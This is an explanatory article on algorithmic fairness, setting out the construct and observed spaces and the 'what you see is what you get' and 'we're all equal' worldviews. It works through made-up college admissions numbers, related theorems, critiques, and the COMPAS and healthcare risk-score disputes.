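# Observed Space and Construct Space: "What You See Is What You Get" and "We're All Equal" in Algorithmic Fairness

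## What a decision system measures and what it is meant to measure

Algorithmic fairness is the field of computer science that studies whether systems that score, rank or select people treat them fairly, and how to determine this. Courts, lenders, employers and universities use such systems, but they seldom have a record of the quality they care about, a problem that predates computers. For example, a college admissions office wants students with potential, but its records contain test scores and school grades.

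Potential is the *construct* here, the attribute that the decision ought to depend on and that usually nobody can observe directly. Test scores and grades are *proxies*, quantities that the office can record and use in its place. To train a statistical model, the college also needs a proxy called the *label*, a recorded outcome for past students that the model learns to predict from their applications. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) uses graduation within six years as the label for success at university. A college can easily get this label because the registrar has the dates, but it can miss successful students. A student who transfers and graduates with distinction elsewhere has no graduation date in the first college's records.

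United States law recognises certain *protected* categories, including race, sex, religion and disability, and a protected group is a set of people who share such a characteristic. Deleting the category from the data rarely prevents discrimination. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that many features that each correlate only slightly with sex, such as visits to particular websites, can together predict it well. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. If 60 of every 100 applicants from one group go on to graduate, its base rate is 60%. Most disputes in this field begin with whether a difference in recorded base rates comes from the people, the recording, or both.

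### Construct, observed and decision spaces

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes this gap mathematically. It models decision-making as a passage through three spaces. *Construct space* contains the true attributes of people that matter for the task. *Observed space* contains the recorded data about them. *Decision space* contains the outcomes, which may be yes-or-no decisions or predictions of how applicants will perform. Each space defines a distance between any two people, so one can ask whether two applicants who are close in true ability are also close in the recorded data, and whether the college then treats them alike.

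Their running example is grit, roughly the passion, perseverance and resilience with which someone pursues a goal. A college might decide that grit is part of potential. Researchers measure grit with a self-report questionnaire, and the score belongs to observed space. Before measuring anything, the college must make some choices that no questionnaire can settle, such as whether it wants to know an applicant's intelligence at birth or at the time of application. Friedler and colleagues list other qualities and their proxies: intelligence and an IQ score; knowledge of a job and years of experience; propensity to commit crime and a family history of crime. The last proxy is troubling because it records what other people did.

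In the framework, a recorded feature may be a noisy version of one true attribute, an unknown mixture of several, or unrelated to any of them, and some true attributes may not be reflected in the data at all. The University of Washington's *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2020), a set of lecture notes on the 2016 paper, illustrates this with hiring. An employer who wants reliable workers can find out whether an applicant finished high school, turned up on time for earlier jobs and stayed in their last job for more than six months. Even with all of this information, the employer may be unable to work out how reliable the applicant is.

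Yeom and Tschantz apply the three spaces to what a model predicts, writing Y' for the construct, Y for the label, Ŷ for the prediction, and Z for the group, which is 0 or 1. For the college, Y' is success at university, Y is graduation within six years, and Ŷ is the model's guess about graduation. For a court passing sentence, Y' is whether a defendant will commit another crime and Y is whether the records will show one. They cite evidence that police arrest black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime, which gives reason to suspect that Y is a racially biased stand-in for Y'.

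### Four definitions of fairness

Demographic parity is the requirement that groups receive the favourable prediction at equal rates. With Ŷ = 1 as the favourable prediction, and the upright bar read as "among those with":

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1]

Demographic parity is also called statistical parity or independence. It is a simplified form of the American legal notion of disparate impact. Regulators use a looser guideline for disparate impact, the four-fifths rule, under which the ratio of the groups' rates should be at least four-fifths. Under demographic parity, the ratio must be exactly one. The formula doesn't include outcomes, so a college could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass if it admitted the same share of each.

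Equalized odds brings the outcome in. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that groups should have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In the college's case the false positive rate is the share of non-graduates whom the model expected to graduate, and the false negative rate is the share of graduates whom it expected to fail. For both y = 0 and y = 1:

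Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = 0] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = 1]

A model that predicts every label correctly always satisfies this criterion, which Hardt and colleagues consider an advantage of the criterion. Such a model violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups.

Predictive parity turns the condition round. It starts from the prediction and requires that a given prediction be right equally often in each group. For both ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1:

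Pr[Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = 0] = Pr[Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = 1]

Yeom and Tschantz apply the condition to both favourable and unfavourable predictions, while *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a paper on risk scores for criminal defendants, applies it only to defendants rated high-risk.

Individual fairness makes no mention of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, ask that people who are similar for the task be treated similarly, and write this as a condition on every pair of people a and b:

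D(M(a), M(b)) ≤ d(a, b)

M(a) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives person a each possible result, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how dissimilar the two people are for the task at hand. When the result is yes or no, D can be the difference between their chances of a yes. If d is 0.1 for two applicants and one has a 70% chance of admission, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. A lottery that gives everybody the same chance always meets this condition, so Dwork and colleagues have the decision-maker choose the rule that best serves its purposes from among those that meet the condition.

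The difficulty lies in defining d, the measure of similarity between people. Dwork and colleagues want d to capture the truth about people, but expect that in practice it will be society's best approximation, perhaps set by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation, and open to revision. Friedler and colleagues place d in construct space. On their reading, an office that calculates similarity from test scores has already assumed that the scores reflect the qualities they are meant to measure.

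### The group criteria on one table

In a made-up example, a college once admitted all 200 of its applicants, 100 from each group, so it knows how each one did. It now runs a model on their old applications and compares the predictions with the students' recorded results.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated, and the model predicted it | 48 | 32 |
| Graduated, but the model predicted failure | 12 | 8 |
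| Did not graduate, but the model predicted graduation | 8 | 12 |
| Did not graduate, and the model predicted failure | 32 | 48 |
| Base rate of graduation | 60% | 40% |

The model predicts graduation for 56 applicants in group 0 and 44 in group 1, so it fails demographic parity. It satisfies equalized odds because the false negative rate is 20% in both groups (12 of 60 in group 0 and 8 of 40 in group 1), and so is the false positive rate (8 of 40 and 12 of 60). It fails predictive parity because 48 of the 56 applicants predicted to graduate did so in group 0 (86%), compared with 32 of 44 in group 1 (73%).

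No amount of tuning would bring the three into line while the base rates stay apart. Chouldechova gives the equation that ties the quantities together within any one group, where p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of favourable predictions that come true, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group 0 this gives 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group 1 it gives 2/3 × 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the table. Now make PPV the same in both groups and leave p different. As long as the favourable predictions are a mixture of right and wrong ones, the two error rates cannot both match. (The public quarrel over COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, grew out of this arithmetic.)

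Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simpler reason. Equalized odds requires the model to make favourable predictions for the same share t of graduates and the same share f of non-graduates in both groups. Its overall rate of favourable predictions is then 0.6t + 0.4f in group 0 and 0.4t + 0.6f in group 1. These rates are equal only when t = f, which means the model predicts graduation no better than chance.

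Individual fairness cannot be checked on this table at all, because counts carry no information about how alike any two applicants are.

### What the table leaves out

These calculations used only the label, the prediction and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria *oblivious* because they depend only on the joint distribution of those three quantities, not on how the model works or what its features mean. Yeom and Tschantz add that none of the three formulas contains Y'. They read the definitions as tests to run on data, and such tests can't use a quantity that nobody has recorded.

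Without a column for success, the table cannot show whether the model's errors fall equally on the two groups. Suppose that 20 of the 60 non-graduates in group 1 succeeded by transferring and finishing their degrees elsewhere, and that the model had predicted graduation for 4 of them, the same 20% as among the other non-graduates. The success rate is then 60% in both groups. But the model predicted graduation for 48 of the 60 successful students in group 0 and only 36 of the 60 in group 1, so its false negative rate for success is 20% in group 0 and 40% in group 1. The recorded table is unchanged, so the model still satisfies equalized odds. If those 20 students instead dropped out, the register is right and the model's error rates are equal across the groups.

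Someone who has to act on the table must therefore make an assumption about the missing column. "What you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) assumes that the recorded data reflect the construct accurately (Y' = Y). "We're all equal" (WAE) assumes that groups have the same distribution of the construct, or should be treated as if they had (Y' is independent of Z). These exact versions come from Yeom and Tschantz. Friedler and colleagues allow small deviations from each assumption and derive a different decision rule from each.

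WYSIWYG is a claim about how records relate to people, while WAE is a claim about people alone, so the two are not opposites. But they cannot both be exactly true where recorded base rates differ, because an accurate record of two equal groups would show equal rates. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) makes this point about predicting students' grades. The construct there is the grade a student should have received had there been no discrimination, which leaves open whether that means only discrimination by the marker or also by the student's previous schools. WYSIWYG and WAE can also both be false. If only 10 of the 60 non-graduates in group 1 had finished elsewhere, the register would be wrong and the groups would still differ, at 60% and 50%.

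### Where the framework came from

Psychologists met the problem first. In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what should be investigated about a test before it is published, and had to distinguish four types of validity. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out one of these, construct validity, which applies when a test is meant to measure something unobservable. Quantitative social scientists have worked with constructs ever since. Their standard tool is the measurement model, which Jacobs and Wallach describe in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) as a statistical model that links an unobservable construct, such as socioeconomic status, to observable data.

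Friedler and colleagues thank Nicholas Diakopoulos and Solon Barocas for pointing them to this literature and inspiring the name "construct space". Their 2016 paper mostly borrows vocabulary from it. A psychologist would go on to validate the measurement, but the paper treats the construct as inaccessible and works out what follows from different assumptions about it.

The three spaces had an awkward feature. In the college example of 2016, grit and intelligence are constructs with proxies of their own, while performance in college, the outcome, belongs to a single decision space. Yet an outcome has a true and a recorded version just as a feature does, which is the very distinction that Yeom and Tschantz's Y' and Y express. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2021), in *The (Im)possibility of fairness*, a later version for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, separate features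 from decisions and so arrive at four spaces:

| | Construct | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Grit, intelligence | Questionnaire score, test results, essays |
| Decisions | How well the student will do in college | Grade average after the first year |

They also caution that the construct spaces in the left-hand column represent only the best current understanding of what matters to a task, which may change.

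Distinguishing four spaces lets a designer make one assumption about features and another about decisions. A college that feeds its applicants' grades and scores to a model unaltered, and then requires the model to give favourable decisions to each group at the same rate, assumes that the recorded features are accurate and that the groups are equal in the outcome. Friedler and colleagues consider this combination consistent and find it in many algorithms that other researchers had already published.

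## How the framework derives a fairness rule from an assumption

In the 2016 paper, Friedler and colleagues name the two assumptions and try to prove which kind of decision rule each one supports. They do this by measuring how much the distances between people change from construct to record, and from record to decision.

A second made-up college has 600 applicants, 300 in each group, and scores them from 0 to 1. Group 0 has 100 applicants at each of the scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and group 1 has 100 at each of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The college first gives each applicant a probability of admission, then later turns it into a yes or a no.

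### Distortion and group skew

Distortion looks at people in pairs. Let f be a map that takes each applicant from a space X to a space Y, for example from true ability to test score. The distortion of f is the smallest number ρ_f that satisfies

|d_X(p, q) − d_Y(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ_f

for every pair of applicants p and q. If two applicants are 0.10 apart in ability and 0.25 apart in score, the test has a distortion of at least 0.15. The worst pair sets the figure for everybody, so distortion cannot show whether a test treats one group worse than another.

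The paper uses the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earthmover distance, to measure how far apart whole groups are. If one group's scores are a pile of earth, this is the shortest average distance the earth must travel to form the other group's pile. The college would have to raise the score of every applicant in group 1 by 0.2 to turn that group's scores into group 0's, so the groups are 0.2 apart.

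The Wasserstein distance works only within a single space, and ability and test scores may not share a scale. To compare them, the paper uses the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance. It matches points in one space with points in the other so that the distances within the two spaces agree as closely as possible, then averages the remaining disagreement. If a test lowers everyone in a group by the same amount, the distances between members don't change, so the GW distance between the group's abilities and its scores is zero.

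Group skew is a ratio of two such quantities:

σ = ρ_b / ρ_w

The numerator, ρ_b, is the distortion between groups. It is the GW between the two spaces, with each group treated as a single point and Wasserstein distances separating the points, divided by the number of pairs of groups. For two groups of equal size, this is a quarter of the change in the distance between them. The denominator, ρ_w, is the distortion within groups, which is the GW between a group in the first space and the same group in the second, averaged over the groups. Because ρ_b is divided by ρ_w, a poor test that blurs everyone's scores alike does not count as biased.

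When every group keeps its shape, ρ_w is zero and the ratio is undefined. The paper avoids this by randomly shifting every point by up to a small radius δ before calculating anything.

Friedler and colleagues use the term *structural bias* for measurement bias, meaning group skew above a threshold t between construct space and observed space. As an example, they cite research finding that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, function differently for African-American candidates. Skew above t between observed space and decision space is *direct discrimination*. A process is *non-discriminatory* if the skew between construct space and decision space is at most t.

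### The two axioms

Under the 2016 WYSIWYG axiom, some map from construct space to observed space distorts distances by at most ε, a small number such as 0.01. Under the WAE axiom, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups in construct space is less than some small ε.

The first axiom is weaker than it looks, because it only requires that a suitable map exist. Suppose both groups in the college have true abilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the test lowers every score in group 1 by 0.2. One could still map each applicant to the score that equals their ability, because all three of those scores occur in the data. This map has no distortion, so the axiom holds even though the test is wrong about half of the applicants.

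In their 2021 magazine version, the same researchers apply the condition to the observation process itself, which must preserve people's relative positions for the task. This closes the gap but sets no numerical limit on distortion. The theorems require that the process that actually produced the records have a distortion of at most ε.

With that repair, and if the scores in group 0 are accurate, the college could be in any of three positions:

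| True abilities in group 1 | True gap | Recorded gap | Axiom that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | WYSIWYG |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | WAE |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Neither |

The recorded gap rules out a fourth, in which both axioms hold.

### Theorem 4.1: accurate records make individual fairness possible

Friedler and colleagues adapt their definition of fairness from Dwork and colleagues. A process is (ε, ε′)-fair if any two people within ε of each other in construct space are within ε′ of each other in decision space. The definition doesn't constrain how the process treats people who are further apart. An *individual fairness mechanism* is a map from observed space to decision space that has low distortion and assigns every available decision to at least one person.

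Theorem 4.1 says that such a mechanism is fair under WYSIWYG. The proof adds up errors. Let r be the distortion of the records and m the distortion of the mechanism. Two applicants within ε of each other in ability are within ε + r in the records, and so their decisions are within

ε′ = ε + r + m

If two applicants are 0.05 apart in ability, and the records are off by at most 0.02 and the mechanism by at most 0.01, then their chances of admission differ by at most 8 percentage points. The proof depends on the repaired axiom because it uses the process that actually recorded the two people.

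An individual fairness mechanism has to meet a stricter standard than the definition of fairness above, because low distortion also requires that people who are far apart in the records receive clearly different decisions. A lottery with equal chances for all is perfectly fair by that definition, but it isn't an individual fairness mechanism.

### Theorem 4.2: the trouble with yes or no

Colleges admit or reject applicants rather than assigning them chances of admission. Friedler and colleagues conclude in Theorem 4.2 that no mechanism can be fair when decisions are discrete, even under WYSIWYG. If a college admits everyone with a score of at least 0.5, an applicant with 0.501 gets in and one with 0.499 does not. Moving the cut-off only changes which similar applicants get different decisions.

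The proof takes for granted that some pair of nearly identical people falls on opposite sides of the boundary. The made-up college has no such pair, because its scores come in steps of 0.2 and any two applicants separated by the 0.6 cut-off differ by at least that much. If the records are accurate, the rule therefore treats all applicants within 0.1 of each other identically.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) supply the missing condition in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*. They require the possible applicants to form a convex set, which means that anyone on the straight line between two possible applicants is also possible. Their standard is slightly different: the difference between two people's treatment may be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, plus a constant β. They prove that a single yes-or-no rule that admits some people and rejects others can meet this standard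 only if β is at least 1. Since yes and no differ by 1, the standard then allows any two people to be treated differently and gives no protection.

Wu and colleagues also propose a solution in which the college works out a fair chance of admission for each applicant, draws one cut-off at random between 0% and 100%, and admits everyone whose chance is at least that high. Applicants with chances of 70% and 72% get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between the two, which happens 2% of the time. If the college drew a separate cut-off for each applicant, two people with identical chances of 70% would get different decisions 42% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that the shared cut-off preserves the fairness of the original chances, including fairness as Friedler and colleagues define it.

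The drawback is an unpredictable class size. In the extreme case, where all 600 applicants have a 70% chance, the college admits either all of them or nobody. The protection also exists only before the draw, because afterwards the cut-off is as sharp as any other. Theorem 4.2 therefore seriously limits fixed cut-offs, but not yes-or-no decisions in general. Dwork and colleagues had avoided this limit from the start by letting the system assign probabilities.

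### Theorem 4.3: equal groups make group parity non-discriminatory

A *group fairness mechanism* is a map from observed space to decision space that leaves all groups within a Wasserstein distance ε′ of each other. When the decision is a yes or a no and ε′ is zero, this is demographic parity. Theorem 4.3 says that under WAE such a mechanism is non-discriminatory, with a group skew of at most

max(ε, ε′) / δ

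Under WAE, any two groups are within ε of each other in construct space, and the mechanism places them within ε′ of each other in decision space. The distance between them therefore changes by at most the larger of ε and ε′, which bounds the numerator of the skew. The random shifting makes the denominator at least δ.

This argument does not use observed space, so the guarantee holds however badly the test distorts ability. That is the main attraction of WAE for someone who distrusts the records.

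The weak point is δ, which is a parameter of the calculation rather than a property of the college. If ε = 0.01 and ε′ = 0.02, setting δ = 0.01 gives a bound of 2, which allows twice as much distortion between groups as within them. Setting δ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.2, and the same college looks safe. According to the paper, the shifting also adds an amount of order δ to the numerator, but the proof omits this. The theorem does establish that the gap between groups hardly changes, but the bound means little unless someone can justify the choice of δ.

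### One college, two rules

The college now compares two rules. The individual rule gives each applicant a chance of admission equal to their score. The group rule first subtracts 0.1 from the scores in group 0 and adds 0.1 to those in group 1, then does the same. Both rules fill 360 places on average.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scores | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Chances under the individual rule | 50%, 70%, 90% | 30%, 50%, 70% |
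| Chances under the group rule | 40%, 60%, 80% | 40%, 60%, 80% |

Suppose WYSIWYG is true. Under the individual rule, everyone with an ability of 0.7 has a 70% chance of admission. Under the group rule, applicants with that ability have a 60% chance if they belong to group 0 and an 80% chance if they belong to group 1. Two such applicants from different groups are identical in construct space but 20 percentage points apart in decision space, so the group rule is unfair.

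Suppose instead that WAE is true and the test takes 0.2 off everyone in group 1. An applicant in group 1 with an ability of 0.7 has a recorded score of 0.5. The individual rule gives this person a 50% chance and an equally able applicant in group 0 a 70% chance. The gap between the groups is 0 in construct space and 0.2 in decision space, which makes ρ_b 0.05. Neither group changes shape, so only the random shifting keeps ρ_w above zero. If ρ_w is 0.01, the group skew is 5. The group rule gives both applicants a 60% chance and leaves the gap between the groups at zero.

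Friedler and colleagues conclude from cases like these that only individual fairness mechanisms achieve fairness under WYSIWYG. Under measurement bias, they write, only group fairness mechanisms achieve non-discrimination, and individual ones discriminate.

The second half of this claim needs WAE as well as measurement bias. In the college's third possible position, the true gap is 0.1 and the test has doubled it. The individual rule keeps the gap of 0.2 and the group rule removes it, so both are off by 0.1, in opposite directions. Friedler and colleagues say a page earlier that when groups really differ, a group fairness mechanism discriminates against the group that performs better. A rule that moved each group's scores 0.05 toward the other's would get this case right, but neither axiom leads to it.

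In the example's WAE case, the group rule is direct discrimination by the paper's definition, because shrinking a recorded gap of 0.2 to nothing creates a group skew between observed space and decision space. Friedler and colleagues describe the aim as avoiding both measurement bias and direct discrimination. But once the records are biased, a college can only reach non-discrimination by introducing a second distortion that cancels the first.

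A mechanism can still achieve individual fairness when measurements are biased, though Friedler and colleagues say that none can guarantee it. In the WAE case, the group rule happens to treat equally able people identically because the test lowered every group 1 member's score by 0.2. If the test had lowered some of their scores by 0.4 and others not at all, the same average correction would have left individuals wrongly placed.

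### Which members of the group?

Suppose the college reversed the group rule within group 1, giving the weakest applicants an 80% chance and the strongest 40%. The groups would still have identical sets of chances, so this would still be a group fairness mechanism. It would also still be non-discriminatory under WAE, because group skew compares the shapes of groups and can match any person in one space with any person in the other. Swapping the best and worst candidates therefore doesn't affect it.

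This can happen without malice. Dwork and colleagues imagine an organisation that looks for talent among people who chose economics. The most talented people in the majority culture go into finance, while those in the minority culture go into science and engineering. The organisation selects the same share of each group but still picks the wrong members of the minority. WAE is a claim about whole groups, so it doesn't help find the right members. Finding them requires information about individuals that is accurate at least within each group.

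### From the theorems to the worldviews

Later work drew on one sentence by Friedler and colleagues more than on any of their theorems: "Choice in mechanism must thus be tied to an explicit choice in worldview." Theorem 4.1 proves that accurate records are enough for an individual mechanism to be fair, and Theorem 4.3 proves that equal groups are enough for a group mechanism to be non-discriminatory. The counterexamples prove that each mechanism can fail when its assumption is false. These results are narrower than the quoted sentence, because they do not prove that anyone who uses a mechanism must hold the matching belief.

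When both axioms hold, nobody has to choose. Dwork and colleagues had already proved that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest difference in admission rates that an individually fair rule can produce equals the earthmover distance between the groups. At the made-up college, this distance is 0.2 in the recorded scores, and the individual rule produces average admission chances of 70% and 50%. If the distance were 0.01, the rates could differ by at most one percentage point. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that the case where both axioms hold is unusual.

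A more damaging objection, from Binns (2019) in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, is that assumptions about the world matter but don't determine whether to use an individual or a group mechanism. If a college concludes that adversity has lowered one group's SAT scores by 100 points, it can treat a 1500 in that group as equivalent to a 1600 in the other, and then treat similar applicants similarly. This is individual fairness under an assumption of measurement bias. Conversely, a college that trusts its data can adopt a group measure such as equal calibration, which requires predicted chances to match actual results equally well in each group but allows the groups' rates to differ.

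The made-up college supports Binns's point. Suppose it first adds 0.2 to every score in group 1 and treats the result as the applicant's record. A rule that subtracts 0.1 from everyone's record is then an individual fairness mechanism with no distortion, and it gives each applicant exactly the same chance of admission as the group rule. So whether a rule counts as an individual or a group mechanism depends on which numbers are called the observed space. Dwork and colleagues had also allowed for this, noting that some admissions offices already add points for disadvantaged students. They proposed finding a new measure of similarity that stays as close as possible to the old one while bringing the groups together.

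Some mechanisms fall between WYSIWYG and WAE. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) describes an algorithm with a parameter, θ, that moves continuously from WYSIWYG at 0 to WAE at 1. A college that believed half of its recorded gap was real could set θ somewhere in the middle.

Researchers have used the framework to classify each other's work. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of ranking algorithms, assigns methods to a worldview according to whether they aim at equality of outcome or equality of treatment. This infers the assumption from the mechanism, which the theorems don't support. An employer might equalise selection rates to stay within the four-fifths rule while believing that the groups differ. Friedler and colleagues could reply that this employer has adopted WAE as a strategy, since they allow it to mean that groups should be treated as if they were equal. The classification would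 then hold, but the worldview would no longer be a belief about the world.

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, reject the framework altogether. They object that measurement bias and non-discrimination are both properties of maps from construct space, which the framework treats as unobservable. They also argue that a bad proxy can only add to a disparity that already exists in the population, and that the remedy is a better proxy, not equal outcomes.

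The first objection is right about the definitions, since nobody can calculate σ for a real college without knowing true abilities. It is a weaker objection to Theorem 4.3, which doesn't require knowing how the test distorts ability, but the theorem does assume WAE, which is also a claim about unobserved abilities. The second objection fits the case in which the test doubles a real gap of 0.1, but as a general rule it assumes that WAE is false. Poe and El Mestari also say that finding group skew means finding that groups are different. This misreads the definition, because when a true gap of 0.2 appears in the records as 0.2, the groups differ and the skew is zero.

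The framework can also handle cases where the decision is about the recorded outcome itself. A lender, for example, may only want to know who will default on a loan, not something as abstract as creditworthiness. The construct and the label are then the same thing, so WYSIWYG is true of the outcome by definition, at least as long as the records of defaults are correct.

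## The case for trusting the recorded data ("what you see is what you get")

Few researchers say outright that recorded data are accurate. Critics usually infer that researchers believe this because their methods take the labels as given. In their 2021 article, Friedler and colleagues count any use of data without modification or further evaluation as adopting WYSIWYG, which covers most of machine learning. But a researcher may use the recorded labels only because there are no others.

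The closest thing to an explicit defence is *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a critique of the popular fairness criteria by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), which Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) expanded under the same title. The usual starting point in both versions is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat equally risky people alike, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that this argument assumes accurate measurements, and they don't claim that recorded outcomes are usually accurate. They call error in those outcomes *label bias* and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle facing the field.

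### What the method needs from the data

Screening for diabetes illustrates the method. A blood test has a cost c, which includes discomfort and lost time, and early treatment brings a benefit b to someone who has the disease. Testing a person whose risk is r is worthwhile if r × b is greater than c, or

r > c/b

If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, doctors should test everyone with a risk above 2%, whichever group they belong to.

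This requires less than full WYSIWYG, because only the recorded outcomes have to be accurate, not the features. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a black and a white defendant who have made the same number of drug sales and pose a similar risk. The black defendant is likely to have more arrests, so a model based on arrest counts rates him as riskier. If the recorded outcomes are accurate, a model that also includes race can learn from past cases that a drug arrest predicts less for black defendants, and give their drug arrests less weight.

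This repair requires the model to use race, which many fairness rules forbid. It also fails when the label is biased in the same way as the feature. For example, if a model uses biased arrest records to predict arrests that are biased in the same way, nothing in the data can correct the bias.

### Why rely on records at all?

Only recorded outcomes let everyone check a prediction, because a forecast of something nobody can observe can't be shown to be wrong. If a tool claimed to measure criminal disposition, its vendor and its critics could argue indefinitely about whether it did, but both can count how many people with a given score the police later arrested.

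Such checks have found real faults. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that in Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a court that relied on the scores would hold women to a stricter standard. Someone who assumed that women and men were equally likely to reoffend would have to dismiss this finding as an error in the records.

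However, checking a prediction against a record only tests how well it predicts that record. Corbett-Davies and colleagues examine a hospital programme for patients with complex medical needs, using a model that predicts which patients will be among the most expensive tenth. The predictions matched recorded costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have at least five chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care and so cost less than equally ill White patients.

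A defender of recorded data can fairly reply that this fault was found using other recorded data, which also contained a better label. The example is still a reason not to trust a label merely because it is available.

Random error is a weaker reason to distrust the data. Friedler and colleagues grant that ordinary statistical techniques can deal with it under WYSIWYG. Suppose a registrar randomly loses one graduation record in ten in each of two groups. True graduation rates of 60% and 40% then appear as 54% and 36%, and dividing by 0.9 restores them. This correction requires no assumption about whether the groups are equal, but it does require knowing how often records go missing in each group.

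Random errors that affect only one group can do harm that is hard to notice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a diabetes model on data with imprecise ages and weights for Asian patients. The imprecision pulled these patients' estimated risks towards their group's average, which was above the threshold for testing. The model recommended testing 97% of them, compared with 81% when the measurements were accurate. Its estimates still matched the actual rates of diabetes, so comparing predicted and recorded rates would not have revealed the problem.

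Some labels are also unlikely to be wrong. A death certificate may give the wrong cause of death, but it is rarely wrong about whether someone died. Loan default is another common example. In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote that a recorded failure to pay corresponds "exactly" to the event of interest, while the expanded version of their paper says only "more closely". The more cautious wording is better, because a lender never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Courts likewise never see what the defendants they detain would have done if released.

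According to both versions of the paper, arrests for violent crime are a better label than arrests for drug offences because they are less distorted by policing.

### The harm done by overriding the records

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from a survey of about 15,000 American adults, in which 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans had the disease. At a risk threshold of 1.5%, doctors would test 81% of the Asian group and 69% of the White group. Demographic parity would require a different threshold for each group. For example, doctors could test 75% of both by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans. This would leave members of both groups worse off, because an Asian American with a 2% risk would miss a test worth having and a White American with a 1.2% risk would take one that wasn't worth the trouble.

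The hospital programme is a less obvious example. It had room for about 1,000 patients. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues filled the places with the patients most likely to incur high costs, 205 of those enrolled were Black. When they required equal false negative rates, so that the programme missed the same share of high-cost patients in each group, the number fell to 113. Black patients incurred high costs more often, so the unconstrained rule had missed a smaller share of the high-cost patients among them. Equalising the shares meant raising the level of predicted risk at which Black patients were enrolled. The number of enrolled patients who actually incurred high costs also fell, from 758 to 747.

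Among women aged 25 to 34, the effect was the opposite. Black women in this group had lower recorded costs than White women, and equalizing false negative rates increased the number of Black patients enrolled. The criterion can therefore help or harm a disadvantaged group, depending on which group has the higher recorded base rate.

The two examples depend on their labels to different degrees. A missed or wasted diabetes test is a harm only if the risk estimates are right. The fall from 205 to 113 is a count of people, so it holds however badly cost measures illness. But since Black patients were sicker than their costs suggested, 205 was probably too few as well. Equalising error rates on a bad label made matters worse, but leaving the predictions alone would not have fixed the problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues endorse changing the label from cost to health.

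### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. ProPublica compared the risk categories COMPAS had given more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County with what happened over the next two years.

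Among people with no recorded reoffence, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants, which means its false positive rate was higher for black defendants. Among people with a recorded reoffence, it had rated white defendants low-risk about twice as often as black defendants, which means its false negative rate was higher for white defendants.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that error rates were the wrong measure. It argued for predictive parity, under which a rating is right equally often for each race, and COMPAS met this standard.

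Corbett-Davies and Goel side with neither, because they consider both pairs of figures poor measures of fairness. They object to error rates mainly because these can change when nobody's treatment does. Suppose a court detains 20 of the 100 black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. Prosecutors then start charging people for minor drug offences and bring in another 100 black defendants, all low-risk. The court releases them and none reoffends. The false positive rate is now 20 in 200, or 10%, although the same 20 people are in jail and the new policy has arguably made black residents worse off.

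A court could also equalise false positive rates by discarding information. Corbett-Davies and Goel took the Broward County data and merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger groups, giving everyone in a group its average score. The original scores ranked a random black reoffender above a random black non-reoffender 76% of the time. When the false positive rates of the two races became equal, that figure was 57%, barely better than chance, and the black defendants whom the court would still detain were no longer the riskiest.

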